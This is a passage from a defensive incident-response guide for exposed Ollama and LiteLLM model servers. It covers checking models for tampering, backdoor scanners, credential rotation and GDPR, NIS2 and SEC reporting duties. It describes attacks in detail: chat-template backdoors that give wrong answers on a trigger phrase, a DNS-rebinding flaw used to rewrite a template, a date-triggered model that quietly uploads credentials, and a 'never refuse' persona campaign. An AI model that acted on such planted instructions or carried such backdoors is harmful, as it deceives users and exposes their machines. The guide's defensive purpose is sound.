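| Parameters | Set randomness, memory length and where an answer stops | The stop word "Warning" ends each answer just before the warning |
| Adapter | Adjusts the weights by means of a small extra file | The model behaves differently although the main weight file is intact |
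| Name | Tells Ollama which of these parts to load | A familiar name loads a different model |

After any of these changes, the service can still start, pass its health checks and reply at the usual speed. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) edited the chat templates of 18 models without changing their weights. When a prompt contained the phrase "please answer precisely", the edited template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the phrase, but changed by less than two percentage points on average without it. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one altered model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

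### Requests to replace the served model

Some visitors to Vectoral's decoys tried to replace the model being served, so that users who requested it by its usual name would get answers from a different one. Lenhard warns that attackers who control the answers could change tool calls and so compromise clients' or developers' machines. For example, a coding assistant may run a command that the model generates. If a replacement model generates a harmful command, the damage happens on an employee's computer, and the server's logs may not show it.

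Lenhard doesn't say how many such requests arrived or what the replacement models contained. The decoys had no real users, so the requests are evidence of what attackers want, not of harm. A separate campaign, partly in French, tried to save a "never refuse" persona as a new model, which would have left the models that staff use unchanged.

On a gateway, a swap can affect only some of the traffic. LiteLLM spreads requests across all entries that share a model name, so a stranger who adds a second entry under an existing name receives a share of the prompts. A test prompt may reach the genuine model and fail to reveal the swap, so the investigator should read the gateway's model table and check the address in every entry.

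### A web page that could rewrite a local model

A stranger can alter a model even if the owner never meant to expose the server. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Oasis Security found in NVIDIA NemoClaw, which runs the OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox. The sandbox is a container and cannot reach a program on the host that listens only on 127.0.0.1, so NemoClaw made Ollama, the model server, listen on all of the machine's addresses. It still showed the user the message "Using Ollama on localhost:11434".

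Ollama normally blocks requests from unfamiliar web pages by checking the host name in the request and the site the request came from. It skips the host-name check when it listens on all addresses. Itach and Luz got past the site check with *DNS rebinding*, in which an attacker's domain name leads first to the attacker's web server and then to the visitor's own machine. The browser treats both as the same site, so a single visit to the page was enough for its script to send commands to Ollama.

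The researchers first considered planting a hidden system prompt, but the agent sends its own, which would replace the hidden one. They changed the template instead, which Ollama applies to every conversation, including the agent's system prompt. In their demonstration, the agent answered a prompt normally before the visit, but its answer to the same prompt afterwards contained a marker they had planted. The model's name, size and listed capabilities looked the same as before.

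Ollama's `/api/show` returns the template to any program that can reach it, so a client can check whether the template has changed. Itach and Luz write that a client cannot detect the change, which is too strong, since they also describe an attacker using `/api/show` to copy the original. However, applications have little reason to check the template before each conversation.

The public record of the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, could lead an owner to skip this check. According to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), the record rates the effect on integrity as "none" and lists only information disclosure and denial of service. It also covers only Linux, although Luz told The Hacker News that the full attack worked on macOS with Firefox. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* reports that NVIDIA's bulletin describes an attacker on a neighbouring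 network who needs no action from the user. Such an attacker can connect to Ollama directly, without a web page.

Accounts of the fix differ too. Luz said version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux, but the Windows route had only a warning. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports that version 0.0.106 does not start its Ollama proxy unless Ollama listens only locally. Checking the listening address is more reliable than relying on the version number.

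Nobody had reported real attacks by 25 August 2026. Anyone who ran an affected version should still check their models, even if an outside firewall blocked port 11434 the whole time, because an attack's commands come from the owner's browser. They appear in Ollama's log as requests from a local address.

### The check, in order

As with the rest of the investigation, this check should use the copied disk, on a clean computer.

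1. List every name and its digest. The model list saved during containment contains each model's name, modification date, size and digest, as Ollama's *List models* shows. This digest covers the whole entry, so it changes if any part of the model changes. On the disk, Ollama keeps a small *manifest* file for each name, with a separate digest for each part.
2. Compare the digests with a trusted source. This can be a fresh download from the model's developer, a backup or a list saved before the exposure window. Developers sometimes update a model under the same name, so a difference from today's download may only mean that the server has an older version. Recalculate the digest of each weight file with `sha256sum`. Ollama uses the digest as the file's name, and an intruder who overwrites the contents can leave the name alone.
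3. Compare templates, system prompts, preset messages and parameters line by line. They are plain text, so the standard `diff` tool will find a single added sentence. In Fogel and colleagues' tests, the hidden block took up fewer than ten lines of templates that can run to hundreds, so reading through a template without a trusted copy is a poor substitute.
4. Look for reused names. Two names with the same digest are copies of one model. If a name promises a large model and the details list a small one, somebody has probably renamed it, as on many of the servers Rapid7 scanned. Check which exact name each application requests, because Ollama reads a name without a tag as `latest`.
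5. Inspect everything that feeds the model or acts on its answers, including adapters, document stores and tool settings.

In step 3, the most suspicious pattern is a condition that searches the user's message for a phrase and then adds an instruction. Fogel and colleagues propose scanning for this combination, but warn that an attacker can hide the phrase by encoding it. Many differences are legitimate, since organisations often add their own rules to a template. Models imported into Ollama can also have a nearly empty template, because by default Ollama passes the user's text to them unchanged. Keeping each approved template in version control makes the next comparison much quicker.

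Adapters are easy to overlook in step 5. An older version of Ollama's Modelfile reference describes an `ADAPTER` instruction that the current version doesn't list, so the investigator should also look for adapters in the manifests of older models. The start command and the model list show which adapters vLLM has loaded. Ollama's *Importing a model* warns of "erratic results" when an adapter and its base model don't match, so strange answers don't prove that an adapter is hostile.

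The investigator should match each passage in a document store to an original file. If a passage has no original, a stranger may have added it to influence the answers. Each MCP server's start command, address and tool descriptions should match the approved settings. The tool descriptions are part of the model's prompt, so changing one sentence in them can have the same effect as changing the system prompt.

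### An example where only the template differs

In this invented case, a developer's machine ran an affected version of NemoClaw. The investigator downloads the same model on a clean computer, recalculates the digests from the files, and then compares the two manifests. The digests are shortened here.

```
                  Clean copy       Developer's machine
Name              llama3.2         llama3.2              same
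Whole entry       91c7e5a04bd2     3f08b6d91ea7          differs
Weights           c4a92e17f05d     c4a92e17f05d          same
Template          6be10d83a29f     d75f4c02b816          differs
System prompt     none             none                  same
Parameters        a83d5b6071ce     a83d5b6071ce          same
Size in bytes     2,019,393,189    2,019,393,402         differs
Last changed      -                12 Aug 14:26 UTC
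```

Checking only the name and the weights would have missed the change to this model. Checking the size wouldn't have helped either, because `ollama list` rounds both figures to 2.0 GB. The digest of the whole entry shows that something differs, and the manifest shows that the difference is in the template.

A line-by-line comparison shows one extra line, which adds an instruction to every system prompt to recommend software packages from an unfamiliar address. Ollama's log for 12 August contains a request to `/api/show` at 14:26 and one to `/api/create` two seconds later, both from 127.0.0.1. The developer was browsing the web at the time and didn't change any models.

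This is confirmed tampering, unless a colleague can explain the line. Restoring the template stops further harm, but the agent may already have followed the planted instruction, so the owner also has to review the code it has written and the packages it has installed since 12 August.

### What a matching digest leaves open

A matching digest means only that two files are identical. If the model was malicious when the owner downloaded it, the copy on the server will still match the source. Third parties produce many of the compressed model files that people run. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded.

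Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained a model to show what a malicious publisher could do. It worked normally until the system date reached 2026, so an owner who tested it thoroughly in December 2025 would have approved it. From 2026, on at least 99.6% of requests, it added a command that uploaded the user's credentials and did not mention this in its reply. The altered models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as harmless ones trained in the same way.

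Digests are much better than ordinary test prompts at revealing a later change. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion values (about 0.0002%) in Phi-2, a small language model, in under six minutes. The altered model produced a chosen word in response to a trigger, but its top prediction for the next piece of text did not change on any of eight ordinary prompts. Comparing its digest with the original's would have exposed the edit immediately.

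When an organisation has *fine-tuned* a model, meaning trained it further on its own data, no outside publisher has a copy to compare it with. Unless the organisation has a digest or backup from before the exposure window, the investigator can only test the weights for hidden behaviour.

### Tests for hidden behaviour in the weights

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase or condition activates. The best recent tests find many of the backdoors that researchers plant, but their results depend heavily on the type of backdoor and on what the investigator can compare the model with.

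*Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, collects recurring phrases and tests whether any sharply changes the model's behaviour. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compares the weights with those of the trusted base model and looks for words that the fine-tuning affected unusually strongly. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gives another AI model a one-page summary of the changed weights and a description of what the fine-tuning should have done. Tanveer's scanner combines several methods and can work without a trusted copy.

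| Test | Needed for comparison | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | 36 of 41 with a fixed output | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | Base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Bulut | Base model, clean fine-tuned versions, description of the intended change | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Tanveer | Nothing, though a trusted copy helps | 4 of 5 | 17 of 17 rated "suspicious" |

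Microsoft's scanner is the most practical of these for an owner with no trusted copy. On 12 altered versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, both from 2025. It also found working triggers in five of six models with a harder backdoor that made them write insecure code. However, the 13 clean models tested are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of no false alarms among them.

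The scanner also depends on the model repeating its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of that assumption on a backdoor activated by an obsessive tone about fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts had anything to do with it. Qin, Hua and colleagues had similar difficulty with triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

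Khilar's perfect score came from small models whose attackers did not try to evade the test. When Khilar trained backdoors to evade it, the test failed on both models at every setting, and the backdoors still worked every time. According to Khilar, the US research programme TrojAI concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Bulut provides the best measurement of false alarms, using 320 clean models, but uses a model with only 270 million parameters. The test missed all 48 backdoors in adapters, a common way to fine-tune a model. A simpler method that ran the model and compared its outputs with the base model's found 41.

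When backdoors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models had a backdoor and Bulut's rates applied to all of them. The test would find eight or nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 22 clean models, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be false.

A clean scan also doesn't rule out compromise elsewhere in the service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Microsoft's scanner does not inspect an agent's external memory or the software around the model.

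### Why replacement usually costs less

An owner who can get the same model from its developer should replace the installed copy, along with its template and settings, and keep the old copy as evidence. Testing the installed copy could take an expert days and would still leave doubt. At 100 megabits per second, downloading the 3.3 GB model in Ollama's sample list takes about four and a half minutes, and downloading a 40 GB model takes less than an hour.

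The owner should download the new copy into an empty model folder. Ollama may skip a download if a file with the expected name already exists, so pulling the model again into the old folder could leave an altered weight file in place. After the download, the owner should compare the digests again and add the organisation's own template or system prompt from version control.

For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent is a backup from before the exposure window or a new copy trained from a clean base model. If the training data was on the same server, it needs checking before any retraining. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments with one small model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. An intruder may therefore have had to add or change hundreds of records, which a comparison with an old copy of the data would reveal.

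If neither option is available, retiring the model is the safest choice. An owner who has to keep using it should remove its access to tools or check every tool call before it runs. In a test by Pallakonda and colleagues, a monitor of this kind caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the malicious calls used the same command, so the monitor may miss malicious calls that use other commands.

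## Replacing credentials and rebuilding the service

A trusted copy of the model does not help much if an intruder still holds the keys and passwords that the server could read. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes an attack that began with one unrevoked key. On 27 May 2026, a configuration file containing a master key ended up in one of LiteLLM's public code repositories. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, an intruder used it to enter an internal tool and found a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner. The intruder used that token to get others, and on 21 October used those to publish a malicious LiteLLM release.

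Deleting the file did not remove the copies strangers had already made. The owner of an exposed service therefore needs a written list of secrets and should tick off each one only after checking that the old value no longer works.

### Listing every secret

A secret belongs on the list if the service could have read it, even if there is no sign that anyone took it.

| Secret | Where to find it | How to revoke it | Where misuse would show |
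|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keys | Gateway's environment, `config.yaml` or database | Delete them in the provider's account | Provider's usage report |
| Gateway master key | `LITELLM_MASTER_KEY`, or `master_key` in `config.yaml` | Set a new value and restart every instance | Admin requests in the proxy's log |
| Gateway salt key | `LITELLM_SALT_KEY` | Start a new database with a new salt key | Nowhere, because the thief decrypts on another machine |
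| Virtual keys (issued by the gateway) | Settings of the applications that use them | `/key/block` or `/key/delete` | Gateway's usage table |
| Database password | `DATABASE_URL` | Change it, then end all open sessions | Database's connection and query logs |
| Cloud role | Metadata service | Revoke active sessions and detach the role from the old machine | Cloud audit log |
| Long-term cloud keys | Environment or `~/.aws/credentials` | Deactivate them in the cloud account, then delete them | Cloud audit log |
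| SSH keys | `~/.ssh` on the server | Remove the matching public key from every machine that accepts it | Login records on those machines |
| Ollama account key | `id_ed25519` in Ollama's `.ollama` folder | Revoke it in the Ollama account's settings | Account's usage page |
| Tool and document-store tokens | Settings of the MCP servers and the retrieval application | Revoke them at the service that issued them | That service's access log |

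If the cloud role could read a central secret store, every secret it could read there also belongs on the list. So do the secrets of neighbouring containers if the service had access to the Docker socket.

Secrets also end up in places where nobody meant to put them. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database but stores usage logs, audit logs and cached prompts as plain text. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy request headers, including working API keys, into the usage logs when an operator used a custom prompt filter. A search of the copied disk and a text dump of the database can find keys like these by their usual opening characters:

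```
grep -roaE '(sk-|AKIA|gh[op]_|hf_)[A-Za-z0-9_-]{16,}' evidence/ > found.txt
```

The prefixes cover many AI providers, Amazon, GitHub and Hugging Face. The search misses passwords, which have no fixed form, and anything compressed or encrypted. The results file contains working secrets, so it needs the same protection as the other evidence.

If an intruder could run commands on the gateway, the owner should replace every virtual key, because the intruder could have read the keys as requests arrived. A thief who only copied the database table did not get working keys, since it contains only their hashes. Virtual keys keep working after the master key is changed, according to LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key*, so the owner has to replace them separately.

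### Old keys first, new keys last

The safest order is to revoke the old keys from a clean device, build a clean service, and enter new keys only there.

Revocation comes first because thieves can use stolen keys within hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that about four and a half hours after the malicious LiteLLM release appeared, the attacker was testing which AI models the victims' Amazon accounts could use. The owner should first revoke any key that someone is actively misusing, then those that give access to other secrets, such as cloud administrator keys and code-repository tokens. In the LiteLLM breach, the intruder used the GitHub token to run build jobs that sent out more secrets, and was mainly looking for provider keys.

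Devices other than the server may also be compromised. The malicious release also stole passwords saved in browsers, so a developer's laptop that installed it is the wrong place to create new keys.

New keys come last because an intruder may still be watching the old system. The RAGFlow hook would have captured any replacement key typed there, and an undiscovered backdoor on a gateway could do the same.

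The new service should also have a new database. LiteLLM encrypts stored provider keys with the salt key, or with the master key if there is no salt key. It cannot change the salt key of an existing database, so new provider keys saved there would be encrypted with the same key as the stolen ones, and an intruder who later obtained a backup could read them. The old database may also contain administrator accounts that the intruder added. The owner can export teams, budgets and model settings, review them, and import only the entries somebody recognises.

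An owner who keeps the old database should back it up before changing LiteLLM's master key. If a salt key is set, the correct method is to change the master key in the settings and restart. In versions before 1.112.0, asking LiteLLM to re-encrypt its data under a new master key makes every stored credential unreadable if a salt key is set.

### Shortening the outage

Applications stop working when the owner revokes their keys, and stay down until the clean service is running. Suppose revocation takes one hour, building the service takes three, and each of 12 applications needs half an hour to get its new key. One person working alone needs ten hours, although the most important application can be back after four and a half if it goes first. If a second person starts building immediately and both then work through the applications, the first application is back after three and a half hours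 and the last after six.

Keeping the gateway's old web address also saves time, because each application needs only a new key. If an application is needed before the gateway is ready, it can connect directly to the provider with a new key that has a low spending cap, as long as it runs on a machine the intruder could not reach.

Advice on routine key changes often recommends an overlap in which both keys work. This is wrong for a stolen key, because the thief can keep using it during the overlap. For example, the advice for MLflow, a platform for managing AI applications, is to create a connection with the new key, move traffic to it, and delete the old one once everything works. LiteLLM can also keep an old virtual key working for a grace period, and its *v1.84.8* includes a fix for that feature. An overlap is suitable only for keys the intruder probably could not read, and even then the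 old key should be deleted the same day.

If nobody knows who uses a virtual key, the owner can block it instead of deleting it, then identify the user by seeing which application breaks. Unblocking the key restores it with its settings, but this is safe only if the intruder could not have copied the key.

### When suspicious cloud activity has no proven link

The hardest credentials to judge are those that someone misused around the time of the intrusion but may have stolen elsewhere. One example is the access key that someone used from Vietnam in June 2026, the day after Darktrace saw a LiteLLM server start mining. The server's cloud role allowed it to use Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models.

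The long-term key belonged to a separate cloud user. The caller used Amazon's command-line tool, which was unusual for that user, and requested `GetSendQuota`, which shows how much e-mail an account may send. The user had not made that request for at least three months. The caller then tried to list Bedrock's models and to run one, but both attempts failed. The caller also tried to create a user with a meaningless name, perhaps to keep access after losing the key.

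The timing and the interest in Bedrock suggest a connection, but neither is strong evidence. Thieves use Amazon keys from many sources to look for AI models. In another case, Sysdig saw an attacker list models, agents and knowledge bases during a sweep across more than ten Amazon services. The server's role and the user were also different identities, so stealing the role's temporary credentials would not by itself have exposed the user's key. Darktrace concluded that it could not link the events.

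The best test is whether the user's key was ever on the server. The ID of a long-term Amazon key normally starts with `AKIA` and appears in the audit log, so an investigator can search the copied disk and database for that exact ID. A match would make theft from the server much more likely, while no match would make it less likely but still possible, because the key may have been only in memory. The victim's server was later offline, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), and if it was shut down, its memory was erased.

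An owner in a similar position can search the cloud audit log in this order:

1. Look up every role and key ID on the list of secrets, starting from the beginning of the exposure window. Amazon's event history shows one region at a time, so repeat the search in each.
2. Compare source addresses, client software and types of call with the previous three months. If a server's role appears with an address that isn't the server's, somebody has probably copied its credentials.
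3. Include failed calls. If Amazon refused a call only because the user lacked permission, the caller still had a working key.
4. Look for new users, keys and roles. These keep working after the owner deletes the key that created them.

The owner can act before knowing whether the two incidents are linked. The calls from Vietnam are enough reason to revoke the user's key, and the miner is enough reason to rebuild the server. The case notes should list them as two separate findings and state that no link has been proved. An owner who assumes that one intruder did both may rebuild the gateway and never look for the laptop or code repository that leaked the key.

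Some precautions help whichever explanation is right. SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* recommends closing SSH to the public internet, giving the gateway only the permissions it needs, and relying less on long-term keys.

### Cleaning in place or rebuilding

Cleaning in place means removing what a stranger added and keeping the same installation. It is acceptable after unauthorised use, or after tampering that affected only models, if reliable records show that no unexplained program started and the version had no flaw that let strangers run commands. The owner then replaces the models, closes the access and changes any secret that may have leaked. Without process events, the owner usually cannot show that no unexplained program started, so rebuilding is safer.

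A host compromise always calls for a rebuild, because a rebuild removes even what the owner has missed. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the intruders left several ways to get back in, and someone cleaning the machine by hand would have had to find every one.

Replacing only the container is enough if it had no special privileges on the host, no access to the Docker socket, and no shared folders that the owner hasn't checked. The altered start-up file in RAGFlow would have survived a restart, but replacing the container would have removed it unless it was in a folder mounted from outside. In the Kestra case, the intruder had access to the Docker socket, so the whole machine needed rebuilding.

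The new system should get data from the old one but no programs. Cornelißen also warns against copying the old configuration without checking it, since it may contain the setting that exposed the service or one that an intruder added.

Rebuilding a service can install malware. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that on 21 October the Docker tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to infected images until 14:20 UTC. Anyone who rebuilt a gateway from one of those images could have given the attacker a complete set of new keys. Checking the signature would not have revealed the malware, because LiteLLM's own release system had built and signed the malicious version.

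LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* advises owners to name an exact version or image digest instead of `latest`. Choosing a version that has been public for at least a week also helps. The malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours and the Docker images were available for less than three, so waiting even one day would have avoided both. Waiting is risky when a release fixes a serious flaw, because attackers may exploit it within days, as they did with LiteLLM's database flaw. If the fix is urgent, the owner can install it immediately and keep the service on a private network with restricted outbound traffic until the week has passed.

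### Conditions for going back online

The service should stay closed until it passes every test in this table.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Login required | A request without a key or password gets status 401 |
| Management routes closed to users | An ordinary user's request to `/api/create` or `/key/generate` gets 403 |
| Outbound traffic limited | A connection from inside the container to an unlisted address fails |
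| Patched versions | The running program reports the intended version |
| Spending limits | A test key with a budget of a few cents stops working once it has spent them |
| Unused cloud features off | A request for an Ollama cloud model fails |
| No unintended access from outside | Direct connections fail over both IPv4 and IPv6 |

For Ollama, a reverse proxy can meet the first two conditions by allowing only the paths that users need. This nginx example leaves out the certificate settings:

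```
server {
    listen 443 ssl;
    server_name ai.example.org;
    auth_basic           "AI service";
    auth_basic_user_file /etc/nginx/ai-users;

    location = /api/chat      { proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:11434; }
    location = /api/generate  { proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:11434; }
    location /                { return 403; }
}
```

Allowing only named paths is safer than blocking dangerous ones, because a later version may add a management route that isn't on the blocked list. Applications that use OpenAI's request format also need `/v1/chat/completions`.

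LiteLLM lists its controls for admin routes and source addresses as enterprise features, so owners of the free version can apply the same restrictions in a proxy. They should also give each administrator a personal account and then turn off the shared administrator login with `disable_env_credential_login: true`. Otherwise, anyone who has read its password from the environment variables can sign in as an administrator until somebody changes it.

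Microsoft recommends blocking all outbound connections except those to the model providers and other services the gateway needs. The allowlist should name individual hosts, since allowing all traffic on port 443 would have let the miner in Darktrace's case reach its pool. Name lookups also need limiting, for example with a DNS server that answers only for the listed hosts.

The minimum versions that fix the flaws described earlier are Ollama 0.17.1 and LiteLLM 1.83.10, the stable release that LiteLLM recommended after the database flaw. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, LiteLLM 1.83.7 had already restricted the MCP test feature to administrators, and Starlette 1.0.1 fixed the related flaw. These versions are now old, so a current release is better unless it is one of the poisoned ones.

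A budget set in LiteLLM may not limit spending. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* explains that budgets have no effect on a gateway without a database, because LiteLLM reads past spending from the database. If a key belongs to a team, the team's limits apply but the key owner's personal budget does not. The provider's account still needs its own spending cap.

An owner who uses only local models can set `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` and restart Ollama. This stops strangers from using cloud models at the owner's expense if the server is exposed again.

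The last test has to come from another network, such as a phone hotspot with no VPN. The addresses here are examples.

```
curl -4 -m 5 http://203.0.113.20:11434/api/tags
curl -6 -m 5 'http://[2001:db8::20]:11434/api/tags'
curl -m 5 https://ai.example.org/api/chat
```

The first two commands should fail to connect, and the third should return 401. IPv6 needs its own test because cloud firewalls often have separate rules for it and Docker publishes ports on both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses by default. Many phone and office networks don't support IPv6, and on those the second command fails even if the server is exposed. Loading a site known to use IPv6 before the test shows whether the network supports it. Cornelißen also recommends checking other ports, domain names, proxies and tunnels.

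The owner should repeat the test after the first restart and again the next day, in case a start-up script has restored an old setting.

### The first weeks after reopening

Someone should check the service daily for the first two weeks and weekly for the next six. Each time, they should compare the models, users, keys and scheduled tasks with a list saved on the day of reopening, and review provider bills and blocked outbound connections. LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* describes a setting, `store_audit_logs: true`, that records changes to keys and teams. Without that feature, comparing daily copies of the key table shows the same changes, except any made and reversed between copies.

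Monitoring for attempts to use old secrets needs to continue for much longer. The master key in the LiteLLM breach went unused for more than four months, as far as the company knows, so eight weeks of checks would have ended before the intruder first used it. A rule that reports any attempt to use a revoked virtual key, database password or SSH key takes almost no resources to run and can stay on for a year or more.

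The owner should reopen the case if any of these happens:

- someone tries an old secret from an unfamiliar address
- the new server tries to contact an address seen during the incident
- a provider bills for use that the gateway did not send
- a user, model or scheduled task appears that nobody can explain
- a secret turns up that was missing from the list

An attempt to use an old secret often has an innocent cause, usually an application that nobody updated, and the source address will normally identify it. If the address is unfamiliar, somebody probably stole the secret, which may change a verdict of "cannot be known" to "confirmed". The investigator should then go back to the copied records to find out how the secret left the server. The rebuilt service can stay online meanwhile, unless the new evidence comes from that service.

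## Who has to be told, and by when

Some reporting deadlines expire one to three days after the owner discovers the incident, which can be long before the rebuild is finished. The owner therefore needs to know on the first day which laws and contracts apply. National laws add details to the rules below, and an organisation should have a lawyer confirm its duties.

### Facts that create a duty

Incidents most often have to be reported because they involve personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information about an identifiable person. Examples include a CV in a document store, a customer's complaint pasted into a prompt, and a log that links prompts to named staff. A bare model server that stores no prompts may hold no personal data, although the Bleeding Llama flaw could still leak prompts from its memory.

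In some sectors, an outage alone can trigger a duty to report. The EU directive NIS2 covers organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and digital infrastructure. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent referrals and a stranger's prompts block it all day, the hospital may have to report the outage even if nobody read any patient records. The outage alone probably isn't reportable if staff only use the model to draft e-mails, because they can work without it.

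Companies listed in the United States have to disclose a *material* incident. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considers information material if a reasonable shareholder would probably think it important in an investment decision. If an attacker used a stolen key to run up a bill of nearly $1 million, that would hardly matter to a company that earns billions, but it could be material for a small one. The theft of source code for an unreleased product could be material even if the attacker ran up no bill.

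Contracts can require notice where no law does. Some customers ask to hear about suspected incidents within 24 hours, whether or not personal data was involved, and many cyber-insurance policies require prompt notice. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that upcoming US rules will give federal contractors 72 hours to report breaches.

Someone who runs a model at home for purely private purposes has no reporting duty under any of these laws. That changes if they use the server for freelance work and store clients' personal data on it.

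### The current rules

Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that hosts a document-retrieval system for a clinic is normally a processor. The table also includes CIRCIA, a US law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure.

| Rule | Who it covers | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
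|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controllers in the EU, and some outside it that serve or monitor people there | Becoming aware of a personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | Data-protection authority |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processors | Becoming aware of a breach | Without undue delay | The controller |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controllers | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected |
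| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in the 18 sectors | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that notice | National response team or authority |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | Critical infrastructure in 16 sectors | Reasonably believing that a covered incident occurred, or paying a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | CISA |
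| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US companies that file reports with the SEC | Deciding that an incident is material | Four business days | The public, through an SEC filing |

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach includes weekends. A controller can send information in stages, but it has to explain the delay if it misses the deadline. It also has to keep its own record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

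Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. For cloud, data-centre and managed-service providers, among others, an EU regulation sets the threshold for direct financial loss at €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The bill of nearly $1 million in the case investigated by Google and Mandiant would have exceeded it. Each EU country puts NIS2 into its own law, so the owner should check the national version. EU banks and insurers report under a separate law, DORA, whose first deadline can be four hours after the firm classifies an incident as major.

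CIRCIA reports are not compulsory yet, because the duty begins only when the final rule takes effect (CISA, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The law firm Covington warns in *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) that the final rule could materially change who has to report. US companies can still have other duties in the meantime. Every state has its own breach law, and some of these laws apply when a stranger gains access to personal data, while others require evidence that the stranger acquired it.

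The SEC's four-day deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", so it can't put it off to gain more time. Foreign companies listed in the US must instead file promptly after disclosing the incident elsewhere.

In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow its rule, according to the legal blog Free Writings & Perspectives. *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) lists no proposal up to 1 September that would change the rule, although the SEC plans a wider review of disclosure.

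The GDPR's deadlines may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to authorities only for high-risk breaches. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate the final text (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing deadlines apply for now.

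### When nobody can prove access

The owner of an open model server may know only that strangers could have reached the data, and the logs that would show whether they did may no longer exist. This is a hard case under the GDPR, which defines a breach as a failure of security that *leads to* the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. An open port is a failure of security, but it doesn't prove that anyone accessed the data.

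The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers a controller aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first. An owner with no logs could argue that it never reached that certainty, so the 72 hours never started.

That argument is risky because it would put owners who keep no records in a better position than those who keep good ones, and an authority is unlikely to accept it after a month-long exposure. Failing to report a breach can also bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But reporting every open port would send authorities too many notices about data that nobody touched, and customers might fear a theft that never happened.

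The owner can best decide whether to notify the authority by looking at what the server held and how much of the exposure window the records cover. If complete records show that nobody reached personal data, the owner can keep the reasons on file instead of notifying. If the server held personal data and the records have gaps, the owner should normally notify the authority and describe the access as unconfirmed, though an exposure of a few minutes may justify a different decision. The owner of a patched model server with no stored prompts, documents or keys usually has nothing to report under the GDPR.

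Whether to tell the people affected depends on how serious the harm could be as well as how likely it is. A small chance that a stranger read someone's diagnosis can justify a warning, while the same chance that a stranger read a list of work telephone numbers probably doesn't.

### A worked timeline

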